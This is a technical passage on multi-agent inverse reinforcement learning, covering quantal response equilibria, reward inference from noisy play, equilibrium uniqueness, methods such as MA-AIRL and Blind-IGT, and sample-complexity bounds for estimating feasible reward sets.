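Psychologists studied this kind of noise before game theorists did. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018) recount in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* that people comparing two lights or two sounds chose less consistently when the difference was small. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) applied the idea to games in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*. In a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), every agent responds noisily to the other agents' policies, which are also noisy responses, so each agent allows for the others' mistakes.

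In the most common version, the logit QRE, the policies satisfy

$$\pi_i(a_i \mid s) = \frac{\exp\left(\bar Q_i(s,a_i)/\lambda\right)}{\sum_{a_i'} \exp\left(\bar Q_i(s,a_i')/\lambda\right)} \quad \text{for every agent } i,$$

where $\bar Q_i$ is the Q-function averaged over the other agents' actions, as before, and $\lambda > 0$ is the noise level. A very noisy agent chooses almost at random, while an agent with $\lambda$ close to zero nearly always takes its best action. (In the formula for MAMQL, $\lambda$ stood for the inverse of this quantity, so a larger value meant less noise.)

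The formula, known as a softmax, follows from a small change to the agent's objective. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient in Games with Entropy Regularization*, define a QRE as an equilibrium between agents that each maximise their reward plus $\lambda$ times the entropy of their policy. Entropy measures randomness and is highest when all actions are equally likely. In a Markov game, the agent collects this bonus at every step, so in state $s$ it chooses probabilities $p(a_i)$ to maximise

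$$\sum_{a_i} p(a_i)\,\bar Q_i(s,a_i) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{a_i} p(a_i) \log p(a_i).$$

Since the probabilities must add up to 1, the derivative $\bar Q_i(s,a_i) - \lambda \log p(a_i) - \lambda$ must be the same for every action at the maximum. So $\log p(a_i)$ equals $\bar Q_i(s,a_i)/\lambda$ plus a constant, which gives the softmax. The objective is strictly concave, so the softmax is the only maximizer.

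### From frequencies to rewards

Substituting the softmax back into the objective gives the value of the state, $V_i(s) = \lambda \log \sum_{a_i} \exp(\bar Q_i(s,a_i)/\lambda)$. Taking logarithms of the softmax then gives $\bar Q_i(s,a_i) = V_i(s) + \lambda \log \pi_i^E(a_i \mid s)$. The Q-function is also the average reward plus the discounted value of the next state, so

$$\bar R_i(s,a_i) = \lambda \log \pi_i^E(a_i \mid s) + V_i(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} \bar P_i(s' \mid s,a_i)\, V_i(s').$$

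Freihaut and Ramponi derive this equation for two agents in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Agent $i$'s equation depends on the other agents' policies, which determine the averages $\bar R_i$ and $\bar P_i$, but not on their rewards, so the feasible set is again a product with one factor per agent.

As in the formula for Nash equilibria, $V_i$ can be any function of the state. If we choose one and compute $\bar R_i$ from it, the sum in the definition of the value reduces to $\exp(V_i(s)/\lambda)$ because the observed probabilities add up to 1. The chosen function is therefore the value function for that reward. The average loss from an action is a known number, $-\lambda \log \pi_i^E(a_i \mid s)$, whereas for an unplayed action at a Nash equilibrium it could be any non-negative number.

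In the one-state game, suppose that agent 1 plays U with probability 0.8 and D with probability 0.2, agent 2 plays L a quarter of the time, and $\lambda = 1$ for both. The future is the same after every action, so the value terms cancel when we compare two actions:

$$\begin{aligned} \tfrac14 R_1(U,L) + \tfrac34 R_1(U,R) - \tfrac14 R_1(D,L) - \tfrac34 R_1(D,R) &= \ln\tfrac{0.8}{0.2} = \ln 4 \approx 1.39, \\ 0.8 R_2(U,L) + 0.2 R_2(D,L) - 0.8 R_2(U,R) - 0.2 R_2(D,R) &= \ln\tfrac{0.25}{0.75} \approx -1.10. \end{aligned}$$

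At a Nash equilibrium with the same frequencies, both right-hand sides would be zero. When the agents are only roughly optimal, there are just as many equations, but they also reflect how strongly each agent prefers one action to the other. Reversing the sign of agent 2's rewards no longer satisfies them, and the zero reward fits only an agent that plays all its actions equally often.

With several states, part of an agent's preference for an action can come from the future rewards it leads to. Suppose U leads to a state worth 2 to agent 1, D leads to a state worth 0, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The Q-values still differ by 1.39, but the discounted future values differ by $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$, so the immediate reward for U must be 0.41 lower than for D.

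The learner also has to decide whether the entropy bonus is part of what the agent wants. *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and Ermon, 2019) gives a definition of QRE in which agents choose by softmax but value the future by expected reward alone. This definition adds $\lambda$ times the entropy of the agent's policy in state $s$ to the right-hand side of the formula for $\bar R_i$. The learner knows this term, so the split still holds, but the inferred rewards can change if agents are more random in some states than in others.

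### A test on people

An experiment by Cooper and others, discussed by Goeree and colleagues, gives an idea of how well the inversion works for real behaviour. Two people each choose D1 or D2. If they choose differently, the one with D2 earns 6 and the other earns 2; otherwise neither earns anything. People chose D1 37 per cent of the time. Against such a partner, D1 earns $0.63 \times 2 = 1.26$ on average and D2 earns $0.37 \times 6 = 2.22$, so D1 is worse by 0.96.

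A learner who assumed a Nash equilibrium would infer a difference of zero. With $\lambda = 2.5$, the noise level that Goeree and colleagues use to illustrate this game, the inversion gives $2.5 \ln(0.37/0.63) = -1.33$. This is closer to the truth and has the right sign, but its magnitude is too large by more than a third. A noise level of 1.8 would have given the right answer. Goeree and colleagues warn that there is generally no reason to expect a noise level that works in one experiment to work in another.

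The inferred values also depend on the assumed distribution of the agents' errors. A QRE can arise when agents misjudge each action's value by a random amount, and the logit formula corresponds to one distribution of these errors. If the difference between the errors for two actions followed a standard normal distribution instead, the equations would still separate by agent. But an agent that plays U with probability 0.8 would value it 0.84 more than D, compared with 1.39 under the logit formula.

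Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, show that without enough restrictions on the errors, a QRE can explain any behaviour in any normal-form game. Suppose D1 is worth 1 and D2 is worth 2, but an agent overrates D1 by 2 nine times in ten and underrates it by 18 the tenth time. Its errors average zero, yet it chooses D1, the worse action, 90 per cent of the time. Goeree and colleagues reply that applied work almost always assumes independent errors with the same distribution for every action, which rules out such cases. With two actions, the one chosen more often must then have the higher average value. An inverse learner needs this assumption even to rank the actions correctly.

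### Is the equilibrium unique?

Freihaut and Ramponi turn to noisy agents partly to avoid multiple equilibria. They state that entropy regularisation gives a Markov game a unique QRE, citing *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* (Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove, 2021). But Leonardos and colleagues prove uniqueness only for weighted zero-sum polymatrix games. In these one-shot games, agents play two-agent games with their neighbours in a network, and some weighted sum of everyone's rewards is always zero. For other games, they prove only that a QRE exists.

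The Stag Hunt is a counterexample to the general claim. If a hunter's partner hunts stag with probability $p$, hunting stag yields $2p$ on average and hunting hare yields 1. Both hunters must use the same $p$ in a QRE, because a hunter with the lower probability would face the partner who hunts stag more often, and would therefore want to hunt stag more often too. So

$$p = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-(2p-1)/\lambda\right)}.$$

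One solution is always $p = 1/2$. To find any others, write $x = 2p-1$, which turns the equation into $x = \tanh(x/2\lambda)$. The right-hand side has slope $1/(2\lambda)$ at zero and flattens on both sides, so it meets the line $y = x$ at two further points exactly when this slope is greater than 1, that is, when $\lambda < 1/2$.

| Noise level $\lambda$ | Probability of hunting stag at each QRE |
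|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.14, 0.50, 0.86 |
| 0.25 | 0.02, 0.50, 0.98 |

The same numbers apply if the hunters repeat the game forever in a single state, so the claim also fails for general-sum Markov games. In this example, noise makes the equilibrium unique only when both hunters choose each action with equal probability. The learner then finds out only that each hunter is indifferent between the two actions when its partner plays this way.

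McKelvey and Palfrey prove that, in almost every game, the logit QRE selects a single Nash equilibrium as the noise goes to zero. The selection starts from random play at high noise and follows one continuous path of equilibria as the noise falls. If hares were worth slightly more than 1, this path would lead to both hunters taking hares. The selected equilibrium is not necessarily the only one, because the other equilibria still exist at low noise, and real hunters may be at one of them.

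Any finite one-shot game has a unique QRE if there is enough noise. Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras (2023) give a sufficient condition in *Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-learning Dynamics*. When the agents' rewards are positively correlated, simulations in *Asymptotic Extinction in Large Coordination Games* (2024) show a unique equilibrium at high noise and several below a critical noise level. For rewards between 0 and 1, Sun and colleagues prove that a standard learning algorithm converges to a QRE if $\lambda$ exceeds twice the total number of actions across all agents. The inequalities in their proof also imply that the QRE is unique, because the distance between two different equilibria would have to be smaller than itself.

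This threshold is very high: 8 for two agents with two actions each. The average rewards of an agent's two actions differ by at most 1, so at that noise level one action can be at most $e^{1/8} \approx 1.13$ times as likely as the other, and every probability lies between 0.47 and 0.53. In the Stag Hunt, with rewards rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, a noise level of 0.25 is enough.

Other conditions depend on the structure of the game. *Convergence and Connectivity* (2025) relies on the fact that strictly monotone games have a unique QRE. Roughly, in such a game the noise pulls each agent towards random play more strongly than changes in the other agents' behaviour pull it away. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DICE*, prove uniqueness under a similar condition for Markov games in which agents have private information. They apply the result to teams of language models. They say the condition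 can be stricter than necessary there, so they treat it mainly as a design guide.

The inversion works even when the game has several equilibria, because it starts from the observed policies, and each agent has only one best response to the others at every positive noise level. In the Stag Hunt with $\lambda = 0.25$, a learner infers that stag is better than hare by 0.96 on average if it observes the hunters at the $p = 0.98$ equilibrium, and worse by 0.96 if it observes them at the $p = 0.02$ equilibrium. Both inferences are correct, because the true average difference is $2p-1$. As with Nash equilibria, though, all the data must come from the same equilibrium.

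Uniqueness matters when someone uses the learned rewards to predict behaviour. Even if we knew the exact rewards and noise level, we could not tell whether two new hunters would hunt stag 98 or 2 per cent of the time. Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, show that a tiny change in noise can make equilibria merge or disappear, so a small error in $\lambda$ can lead to a large error in the prediction.

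Freihaut and Ramponi also report that, in simple games, rewards inferred from QRE play correlate better with the true rewards than those inferred from Nash play, and do not create new pure equilibria. They attribute this to the uniqueness of the equilibrium and to the wider range of actions that noisy agents take. The wider range helps even without uniqueness, because a noisy agent plays every action and so gives the learner an equation for each comparison between actions. An unplayed action at a Nash equilibrium gives only an inequality.

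### MA-AIRL

In 2019, Yu and colleagues extended inverse reinforcement learning with noisy agents to large Markov games, using a method called MA-AIRL. They wanted to find the rewards that make the observed actions most likely, which requires the probability of each joint action under given rewards. A QRE gives only equations that the policies must satisfy, so they introduced a different equilibrium, the logistic stochastic best response equilibrium (LSBRE).

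In a one-shot game, the LSBRE is the long-run distribution of joint actions when agents repeatedly take turns revising their actions. On its turn, agent $i$ sees the others' current actions and chooses $a_i$ with probability proportional to $\exp(R_i(a_i,a_{-i})/\lambda)$. In a Markov game, Q-values replace the rewards, and the construction works backwards from the last step.

An LSBRE is always unique, but the agents' actions can be correlated. In the Stag Hunt with $\lambda = 1$, each hunter chooses stag half the time, as in the QRE, but the two make the same choice 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent in the QRE. With $\lambda = 0.25$ they agree 98 per cent of the time, equally often on stag and on hare. The LSBRE is unique because it mixes these two conventions, whereas a pair of hunters at a QRE stays with one of them.

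The long-run frequencies usually have no simple formula, so Yu and colleagues replace the joint log-likelihood with a pseudolikelihood. This adds up the log-probability of each agent's action given what the others did:

$$\log \pi(a \mid s) \quad \longrightarrow \quad \sum_i \log \pi_i(a_i \mid a_{-i}, s;\, \omega_i),$$

where $\omega_i$ contains the parameters of agent $i$'s reward. In a one-shot game with $\lambda = 1$, the term for agent $i$ is

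$$R_i(a_i,a_{-i}) - \log \sum_{a_i'} \exp R_i(a_i',a_{-i}).$$

Each term contains one agent's reward, so the learner can maximise the terms separately. Yu and colleagues prove that a solution to this problem approaches the maximiser of the joint likelihood as the amount of data grows. The argument requires the conditional probabilities in the long-run frequencies to match those the agents use when they revise their actions. The match is exact if all agents share one reward function, for example, but only approximate in general.

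The pseudolikelihood can mislead a learner if agents choose independently. The frequency of an agent's action is then the same whatever the others do, so the learner would conclude that the agent's preference doesn't depend on their actions either. If two hunters are at the 0.98 equilibrium with $\lambda = 0.25$, the learner would infer that hunter 1 prefers stag by 0.96 even when hunter 2 takes a hare, although hunter 1 would actually prefer hare by 1 in that case.

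To avoid computing the sum over actions in large games, MA-AIRL trains a classifier for each agent to distinguish demonstrated play from generated play, and trains the agent's policy to make the two harder to distinguish. Each classifier contains a reward function with a separate term for potential shaping. The agents train at the same time because generating play requires all their policies, but each has its own reward function.

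Yu and colleagues compared MA-AIRL with MA-GAIL in three simulated tasks, using 200 demonstrations of 50 steps each from trained agents. In navigation, three agents cooperate to reach three landmarks. In communication, a speaker guides a listener to a landmark. The third task is a version of Keep-Away. For this task, the table gives the return of the agent trying to reach the landmark against an expert opponent. The correlations are between the learned and true rewards.

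| | Navigation | Communication | Keep-Away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return, expert | −43.2 | −12.71 | −6.80 |
| Return, MA-GAIL | −52.8 | −12.81 | −6.98 |
| Return, MA-AIRL | −47.5 | −12.73 | −6.79 |
| Correlation, MA-GAIL | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Correlation, MA-AIRL | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.69 |

The difference in returns is clear only in navigation, since in the other two tasks it is smaller than the reported variation between runs. MA-AIRL's rewards correlate much better with the true rewards than MA-GAIL's do, but MA-GAIL is a weak benchmark for this because its classifier becomes uninformative as training succeeds. MA-AIRL did poorly in later tests by Haynam and colleagues.

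### Reward scale and noise level

MA-AIRL sets $\lambda$ to 1 instead of estimating it. Yu and colleagues say that this loses no generality, which is true only if the scale of the rewards does not matter. The softmax depends on the ratio $\bar Q_i/\lambda$, so doubling both an agent's rewards and its noise level leaves its behaviour unchanged. An agent that plays U 80 per cent of the time may value it 1.39 more than D with $\lambda = 1$, or 2.77 more with $\lambda = 2$. We cannot tell from its behaviour which is the case. The correlations in the table above do not help, because multiplying a reward by a positive constant does not change them.

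Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, deal with this problem in two-agent zero-sum games. They write the reward as a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights $\theta$. Building on the linear equations that Liao and colleagues use when the noise level is known, they obtain

$$X\theta = \lambda y.$$

Each row of $X$ compares the average features of two actions, and the matching entry of $y$ is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The learner knows or can estimate both, but any solution $(\theta,\lambda)$ can be multiplied by a positive constant. To fix the scale, Virk and colleagues assume that the length of the vector $\theta$ is a known number $C$. Their method, Blind-IGT, then has three steps:

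1. Estimate the two policies from the observed actions and use them to build $X$ and $y$.
2. Solve $X\beta = y$ by least squares, where $\beta$ stands for the ratio $\theta/\lambda$.
3. Set $\hat\lambda = C/\lVert\beta\rVert$ and $\hat\theta = \hat\lambda\beta$.

They prove that this determines the weights and the noise level uniquely if and only if the columns of $X$ are linearly independent and at least one agent does not play all its actions equally often. If both agents play uniformly, $y$ is zero and the learner cannot even find the direction of $\theta$.

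Virk and colleagues tested Blind-IGT on random games with ten actions per agent, five true weights (a vector of length 1), a true noise level of 2 and 10,000 observations. Its average error was 0.12, compared with 0.14 for a method given the true noise level. When the second method was given a noise level of 1 or 4 instead, its error rose to 0.50 or 1.04. Halving or doubling the true weight vector would give errors of 0.5 or 1, so the wrong noise level mainly affected the scale of the estimated weights.

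Blind-IGT estimated the scale well because it was given the true length of $\theta$, and knowing that length is as informative as knowing the noise level. When Virk and colleagues gave it lengths between a tenth of the true value and ten times that value, its estimate of the noise level was wrong by the same factor. The direction of $\theta$ remained accurate, so the learner could still recover the relative importance of the features.

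In a general-sum game, each agent has its own rewards and can have its own noise level, so a learner can fix the scale of the rewards separately for each agent, and the learning problem still splits by agent. The learned rewards are then in different units for different agents, so it would be meaningless to add them up or use them to compare how much two agents care about an outcome.

A noise level that is unknown but the same for everyone links the agents. In the one-state game, the average differences become $1.39\lambda$ for agent 1 and $-1.10\lambda$ for agent 2. If we learned from another source that agent 1's difference is 2.77, we would know that $\lambda = 2$ and that agent 2's is −2.20. The joint feasible set is therefore no longer a product, but the link is only a common scale factor. The learner can still solve each agent's problem separately with $\lambda = 1$ and multiply all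 the rewards by the same number afterwards.

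## What changes when policies are estimated from data?

A learner usually sees actions rather than policies, so it has to use estimated action probabilities in the constraints. The estimated feasible set is still a product of one set per agent, but an error in estimating one agent's policy can affect the other agents' sets, because each agent's constraints use estimates of the other agents' policies.

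In the one-state game, agent 2 plays L with probability 0.25. If the learner estimates 0.3 instead, agent 1's equation becomes

$$0.3R_1(U,L) + 0.7R_1(U,R) = 0.3R_1(D,L) + 0.7R_1(D,R).$$

The rewards in our table (3 and 0 for U, 0 and 1 for D) no longer satisfy agent 1's equation, because the left side is 0.9 and the right side is 0.7. Agent 2's equation stays the same, because it contains only agent 1's probabilities. A mistake about agent 2's behaviour therefore distorts what the learner infers about agent 1's reward. If there were a third agent, the same mistake would distort that agent's equation too.

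### The cost of imperfect clones

Fu and colleagues work out how such errors affect IESAR, which clones the other agents' policies and then runs single-agent IRL against the clones. Suppose that in every state each clone is within total variation distance $c$ of the real policy, so that the two never differ by more than $c$ in the probability of any set of actions. Suppose also that rewards lie between $-r_{\max}$ and $r_{\max}$, and that the single-agent algorithms are $\varepsilon$-utility matching against the clones. By Theorem 4.3, the policy $\hat\pi_i$ trained on the learned reward then satisfies

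$$\max_{R \in \mathcal R} \left| J_R(\hat\pi_i, \tilde\pi_{-i}) - J_R(\pi_i^E, \pi_{-i}^E) \right| \le \varepsilon + \frac{2\, r_{\max}\, n\, c}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\tilde\pi_{-i}$ stands for the clones and $J_R$ is agent $i$'s expected return under the reward $R$.

The factor $nc$ comes from adding up the errors of the $n-1$ clones at each step and rounding $n-1$ up to $n$. By step $t$, a clone has had $t+1$ chances to act differently from the real agent, and the discounted sum of these counts is $\sum_t \gamma^t (t+1) = 1/(1-\gamma)^2$. (The printed proof counts $t$ chances, which omits the current step, but the final bound is correct.) The factor $2r_{\max}$ is the most that a single step's reward can change.

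With two agents, $r_{\max} = 1$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $c = 0.01$, the added error is 4, while returns lie between −10 and 10. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the added error is 400, which is too large to be useful because returns lie between −100 and 100.

The square in the denominator reflects a real effect. Suppose agent 2 never makes a certain mistake, but its clone makes it with probability 0.01 at each step, and the mistake changes agent 1's reward from 1 to −1 from then on. With $\gamma = 0.9$, agent 1's return falls from 10 to about 8.2. The bound would allow a fall of 2 if it used $n-1$ instead of $n$.

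The condition on $c$ is hard to meet because it covers every state, including ones the agents never reach. In the earlier example of the traveller and the guard, the learner never sees the guard act. If the cloned guard looks away, the traveller would do better to slip through than to pay. The learner would then wrongly exclude the traveller's true reward, even if it had observed the traveller's policy perfectly.

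Fu and colleagues suggest combining this bound with Theorem 4.1, which shows that the observed policies are an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium of the learned rewards. The cloning error then counts twice, because replacing the clones with the real agents can both lower the return from agent $i$'s observed policy and raise the return from its best deviation. The Nash gap under the learned rewards is therefore at most $\varepsilon + 4r_{\max}(n-1)c/(1-\gamma)^2$.

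### The distance between two reward sets

Theorem 4.3 is about behaviour. To ask how well a learner can estimate the feasible set itself, we need a distance between sets of rewards. Barbara and colleagues use the Hausdorff distance:

$$H(\mathcal F, \hat{\mathcal F}) = \max\left\{ \sup_{r \in \mathcal F}\, \inf_{\hat r \in \hat{\mathcal F}} \lVert r - \hat r \rVert_\infty,\ \ \sup_{\hat r \in \hat{\mathcal F}}\, \inf_{r \in \mathcal F} \lVert r - \hat r \rVert_\infty \right\}.$$

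Here $\lVert r - \hat r\rVert_\infty$ is the largest difference between matching entries. The first term is the largest distance from any true feasible reward to its nearest neighbour in the estimated set, and the second term is the same with the two sets swapped. Both terms are needed because a learner could make the first zero by returning every possible reward, or the second zero by returning only the zero reward.

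Barbara and colleagues study one-shot games between two agents with $k$ actions each and rewards between −1 and 1. The learner sees independent samples of the agents' actions and must return a set within $\varepsilon$ of the true set with probability at least $1-\delta$.

### Why exact equilibria can be impossible to learn from

Their first result is that no amount of data is enough in general. Suppose agent 2 always plays L, and compare two possible policies for agent 1. If agent 1 always plays D, the only constraint on its reward is

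$$R_1(D,L) \ge R_1(U,L).$$

If agent 1 plays U with some positive probability $p$, however small, it must be indifferent:

$$R_1(D,L) = R_1(U,L).$$

The first set contains a reward function that assigns 1 to (D,L) and −1 to (U,L). Every reward function in the second set assigns the same value to both, so it differs from the first by at least 1 at one of them. The Hausdorff distance between the sets is therefore at least 1 for every positive $p$, even though the two policies become almost identical as $p$ shrinks.

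If $p$ is one in a thousand, a learner that watches 1,000 rounds still has a 37 per cent chance of never seeing U. Barbara and colleagues prove that a learner watching an agent that always plays D needs at least

$$\frac{\log(1/4\delta)}{\log(1/(1-p))}$$

rounds on average to rule out the other policy. For $\delta = 0.01$ this is about 3,200 rounds when $p = 0.001$ and 3.2 million when $p$ is one in a million. Since $p$ can be arbitrarily small, no finite number is enough.

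In this example, a learner that misses a rare action uses the inequality where it should use the equation, so its set of possible rewards is too large but still contains the true reward. Mistakes by the agents, such as the hunter once going after a hare, are more harmful because they lead the learner to exclude the true reward.

### How much data is enough?

The difficulty disappears if the learner knows that agents play each of their actions either never or with probability at least $p_{\min}$. Barbara and colleagues then prove that the number of rounds required is of order

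$$\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\log(1/(1-p_{\min}))} + \frac{k + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

The first term is the number of rounds it takes to see every played action, and the second is the number needed to estimate the probabilities. No method can do better in the worst case, apart from constants and logarithmic factors. A simple method achieves this rate. It counts how often the agents play each action and returns all rewards under which the observed frequencies are an equilibrium.

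With 10 actions per agent, $p_{\min} = 0.01$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the terms are about 300 and 1,300. These values illustrate how the requirement scales but can't be used as a sample size, since the guarantee requires about 2.2 million rounds once the proof's constants and logarithms are included.

The proof also identifies whose errors matter. Once the learner knows which actions the agents play, every feasible reward for agent 1 has a neighbour in the estimated set that differs from it by at most

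$$4\,\lVert \pi_2^E - \hat\pi_2 \rVert_1$$

in any entry, where the norm adds up the errors in agent 2's probabilities. The corresponding bound for agent 2's reward contains only the errors in agent 1's probabilities.

To find the neighbour, Barbara and colleagues adjust agent 1's reward for each action just enough to restore the indifference, then rescale so that all entries stay between −1 and 1. In the one-state game with 0.3 in place of 0.25, we can restore the indifference by changing the rewards for U from 3 and 0 to 2.9 and −0.1, and those for D from 0 and 1 to 0.1 and 1.1. Both actions then earn 0.8 on average. Each entry changes by 0.1, while the general bound, scaled to rewards of this size, allows a change of up to 1.2.

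In a zero-sum game, one table has to satisfy both agents' constraints, so adjusting it for one agent can break the other's. Barbara and colleagues obtain the same rates in this setting, but they have to account for the errors in the two policies one after the other.

### Approximate equilibria

The jump disappears at an approximate equilibrium, where each agent can gain at most $\alpha$ by deviating. In the two-action example, let $g$ be the amount by which agent 1 prefers D to U when agent 2 plays L. If agent 1 plays U with probability $p$, it loses $pg$ compared with always playing D, so the upper limit on $g$ is $\alpha/p$ instead of zero. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, so $g$ cannot exceed 2, and the limit has no effect until $p$ exceeds $\alpha/2$. A very rare action therefore hardly changes the feasible set.

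The set still changes quickly when $p$ is close to $\alpha/2$. If $\alpha = 0.01$, then $p = 0.005$ allows $g$ to be as large as 2, but $p = 0.01$ only allows it to be 1. To locate the boundary of the set, the learner has to estimate a probability of about $\alpha$ with a small relative error. This takes a number of rounds proportional to $1/\alpha$. Barbara and colleagues prove that any learner needs at least order

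$$\frac{k + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2 \alpha}$$

rounds in the worst case, and that the counting method achieves this when $\varepsilon$ is at most of order $1/\sqrt{k}$. For larger $\varepsilon$, their upper bound has an extra term of order $\sqrt{k}\log(1/\delta)/(\varepsilon\alpha)$, which comes from actions that the agents play but the learner has not yet seen.

An agent that loses at most $\alpha$ in total can only rarely play actions with large losses. If these actions each lose the maximum of 2, their combined probability is at most $\alpha/2$. The observed frequency of such a rare event varies little in absolute terms. Without this fact, a simpler argument based on errors in the probabilities of all the actions would give $1/\alpha^2$ instead of $1/\alpha$.

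With $\alpha = 0.01$ and the other numbers as before, the rate is 130,000 instead of about 1,600, but the learner no longer has to assume a minimum probability. A learner watching an exact equilibrium can also estimate the set for a positive $\alpha$. This set contains the true rewards and others under which the agents could gain a little by deviating.

### Noisy agents in Markov games

At a quantal response equilibrium, agents play every action with positive probability, so there are no inequalities that could turn into equations. But the inferred reward contains $\lambda \log \pi_i^E(a_i \mid s)$, and the logarithm is very sensitive to errors in small probabilities. Estimating 0.02 instead of 0.01 changes the logarithm by 0.69, while estimating 0.51 instead of 0.50 changes it by only 0.02.

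Theorem 3.7 of *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* bounds the resulting error for two agents. Freihaut and Ramponi start from a feasible reward $R_1$ and construct a reward $\hat R_1$ that is feasible for the estimated policies and transition rule. At the joint action $(a_1,a_2)$, the bound on $|R_1 - \hat R_1|$ is

$$\begin{aligned} \frac{1}{\pi_2(a_2 \mid s)\,\hat\pi_2(a_2 \mid s)} \Big( &\lambda \left|\log \pi_1(a_1 \mid s) - \log \hat\pi_1(a_1 \mid s)\right| \\ &+ \gamma \max_b \Big|\sum_{s'} \big(P - \hat P\big)(s' \mid s,a_1,b)\, V_1(s')\Big| \\ &+ R_{\max} \lVert \pi_2(\cdot \mid s) - \hat\pi_2(\cdot \mid s) \rVert_1 \Big), \end{aligned}$$

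where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of a reward. The version in the appendix is twice as large, to allow for rescaling the rewards. The three terms in brackets come from errors in agent 1's policy, the transition rule and agent 2's policy.

One term is missing, because an error in agent 2's policy also changes which states agent 1 expects to reach, even when the transition rule is exact. In an earlier example, U led to state 2 with probability 0.8 if agent 2 played L and 0.4 if it played R. Estimating the probability of L as 0.35 instead of 0.25 raises agent 1's estimated chance of reaching state 2 after U from 0.5 to 0.54. If that state is worth 10 more than the alternative and $\gamma = 0.9$, the inferred reward for U changes by 0.36. Freihaut and Ramponi include this effect later in the paper, when they bound the error in the induced transition rule.

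The fraction in front, by contrast, is avoidable. It arises because the proof corrects agent 1's average reward by changing the entry for only one of agent 2's actions. If agent 2 plays L with probability 0.01, raising the average by 0.01 this way requires raising the entry for L by 1. Raising the entries for both L and R by 0.01 has the same effect on the average, so there is a much closer feasible reward, as long as the limit on the size of rewards allows such small changes.

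Freihaut and Ramponi use the error bound to calculate how much data is enough. Their learner has a generative model, a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and joint action it chooses. They require that every feasible reward has a counterpart in the estimated set whose equilibria are within $\varepsilon$ of equilibrium in the true game, allowing for the agents' noise, and the same in the other direction. If every action has probability at least $\Delta_{\min}$, Theorem 3.9 gives a sufficient number of samples of order

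$$\frac{\gamma^2 R_{\max}^2\, |S|\,|A_1|\,|A_2|}{(1-\gamma)^4\, \varepsilon^2\, \Delta_{\min}^4},$$

ignoring logarithms. For 10 states, 5 actions per agent, $\gamma = 0.9$, $R_{\max} = 1$, $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\Delta_{\min} = 0.1$, this is about 20 billion. The factor $1/\Delta_{\min}^4$ accounts for 10,000 of it and comes largely from the avoidable fraction. The proof also bounds that fraction by a quantity that shrinks to zero with more data, although the fraction is never below 1. Spreading the correction over all of agent 2's actions avoids this problem too.

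Liao and colleagues bound the Hausdorff distance for noisy agents in zero-sum Markov games. Their method needs more data when the features that describe the game are nearly redundant.

### Why the number of joint actions still matters

The product $|A_1||A_2|$ in Theorem 3.9 comes from the transition rule. The learner has to estimate $|S||A_1||A_2|$ next-state distributions, one for each state and joint action. The policies take far fewer samples to estimate. In the proof, the number of samples grows with $|S||A_2|$ for agent 2's policy and with $|S|$ for agent 1's, up to logarithmic factors. With 10 states and 5 actions per agent, two agents have 250 combinations of state and joint action. Six agents have 156,250, but their policies have only 300 entries in total.

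The one-shot games of Barbara and colleagues have no transition rule, and the data needed grow with $k$ rather than $k^2$, even though each agent has $k^2$ unknown rewards. Freihaut and Ramponi's analysis of pure equilibria in Markov games also suggests that growth with the number of joint actions comes from estimating the transition rule. If the learner knows that the agents never randomise, it can learn their policies by seeing each agent act once in each state, but the total data it needs still grow with the number of joint actions.

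Solving for one agent's reward at a time does not remove this cost. Agent 1's induced MDP has only $|S||A_1|$ transition distributions, but Freihaut and Ramponi average the estimated joint dynamics over agent 2's estimated policy to get each one. In Theorem 4.2, they find that estimating these distributions alone takes a number of samples proportional to $|S||A_1||A_2|/\varepsilon^2$. The version in the appendix has another factor of $|S|$, which is needed because each distribution covers $|S|$ possible next states.

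A learner could avoid estimating the joint dynamics by recording where agent 1's actions lead while agent 2 follows its own policy. Each recorded next state is then a sample from agent 1's induced MDP. MAMQL uses its data this way. But these samples describe agent 1's problem only while agent 2 keeps to that policy. Theorem 3.9 covers the equilibria of the learned game, where agent 2 may behave differently, so its guarantee also depends on joint actions that the agents rarely play.

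## What do the learned rewards leave unknown?

With unlimited data, a learner knows every agent's policy exactly, and the estimation errors of the previous section disappear. But it learns only how an agent ranks its actions against what the other agents actually did. Fu and colleagues note that in a one-shot game, single-agent IRL therefore recovers only the row of an agent's reward table, or the combination of rows, that corresponds to what the opponents played.

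This is harmless as long as the other agents behave as before. It becomes a problem when someone uses the learned rewards to predict how an agent will act against a new opponent, or to compute an equilibrium from scratch.

### Chicken

Fu and colleagues demonstrate the problem with Chicken, a game in which two drivers approach a junction. A driver who goes straight while the other swerves gains a little, but if both go straight, they crash. Driver 1's reward comes first in each cell. (The paper prints the true rewards in the opposite order from the learned ones.)

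| True rewards | Driver 2: swerve | Driver 2: straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1: swerve** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Driver 1: straight** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

In one equilibrium, driver 1 swerves and driver 2 goes straight. Fu and colleagues ran IESAR, their single-agent reduction, on this equilibrium. They let each driver's reward depend only on that driver's own action and required the absolute values in each driver's reward table to sum to 1. IESAR returned the following rewards.

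| Learned rewards | Driver 2: swerve | Driver 2: straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1: swerve** | 0.255, −0.233 | 0.255, 0.267 |
| **Driver 1: straight** | −0.245, −0.233 | −0.245, 0.267 |

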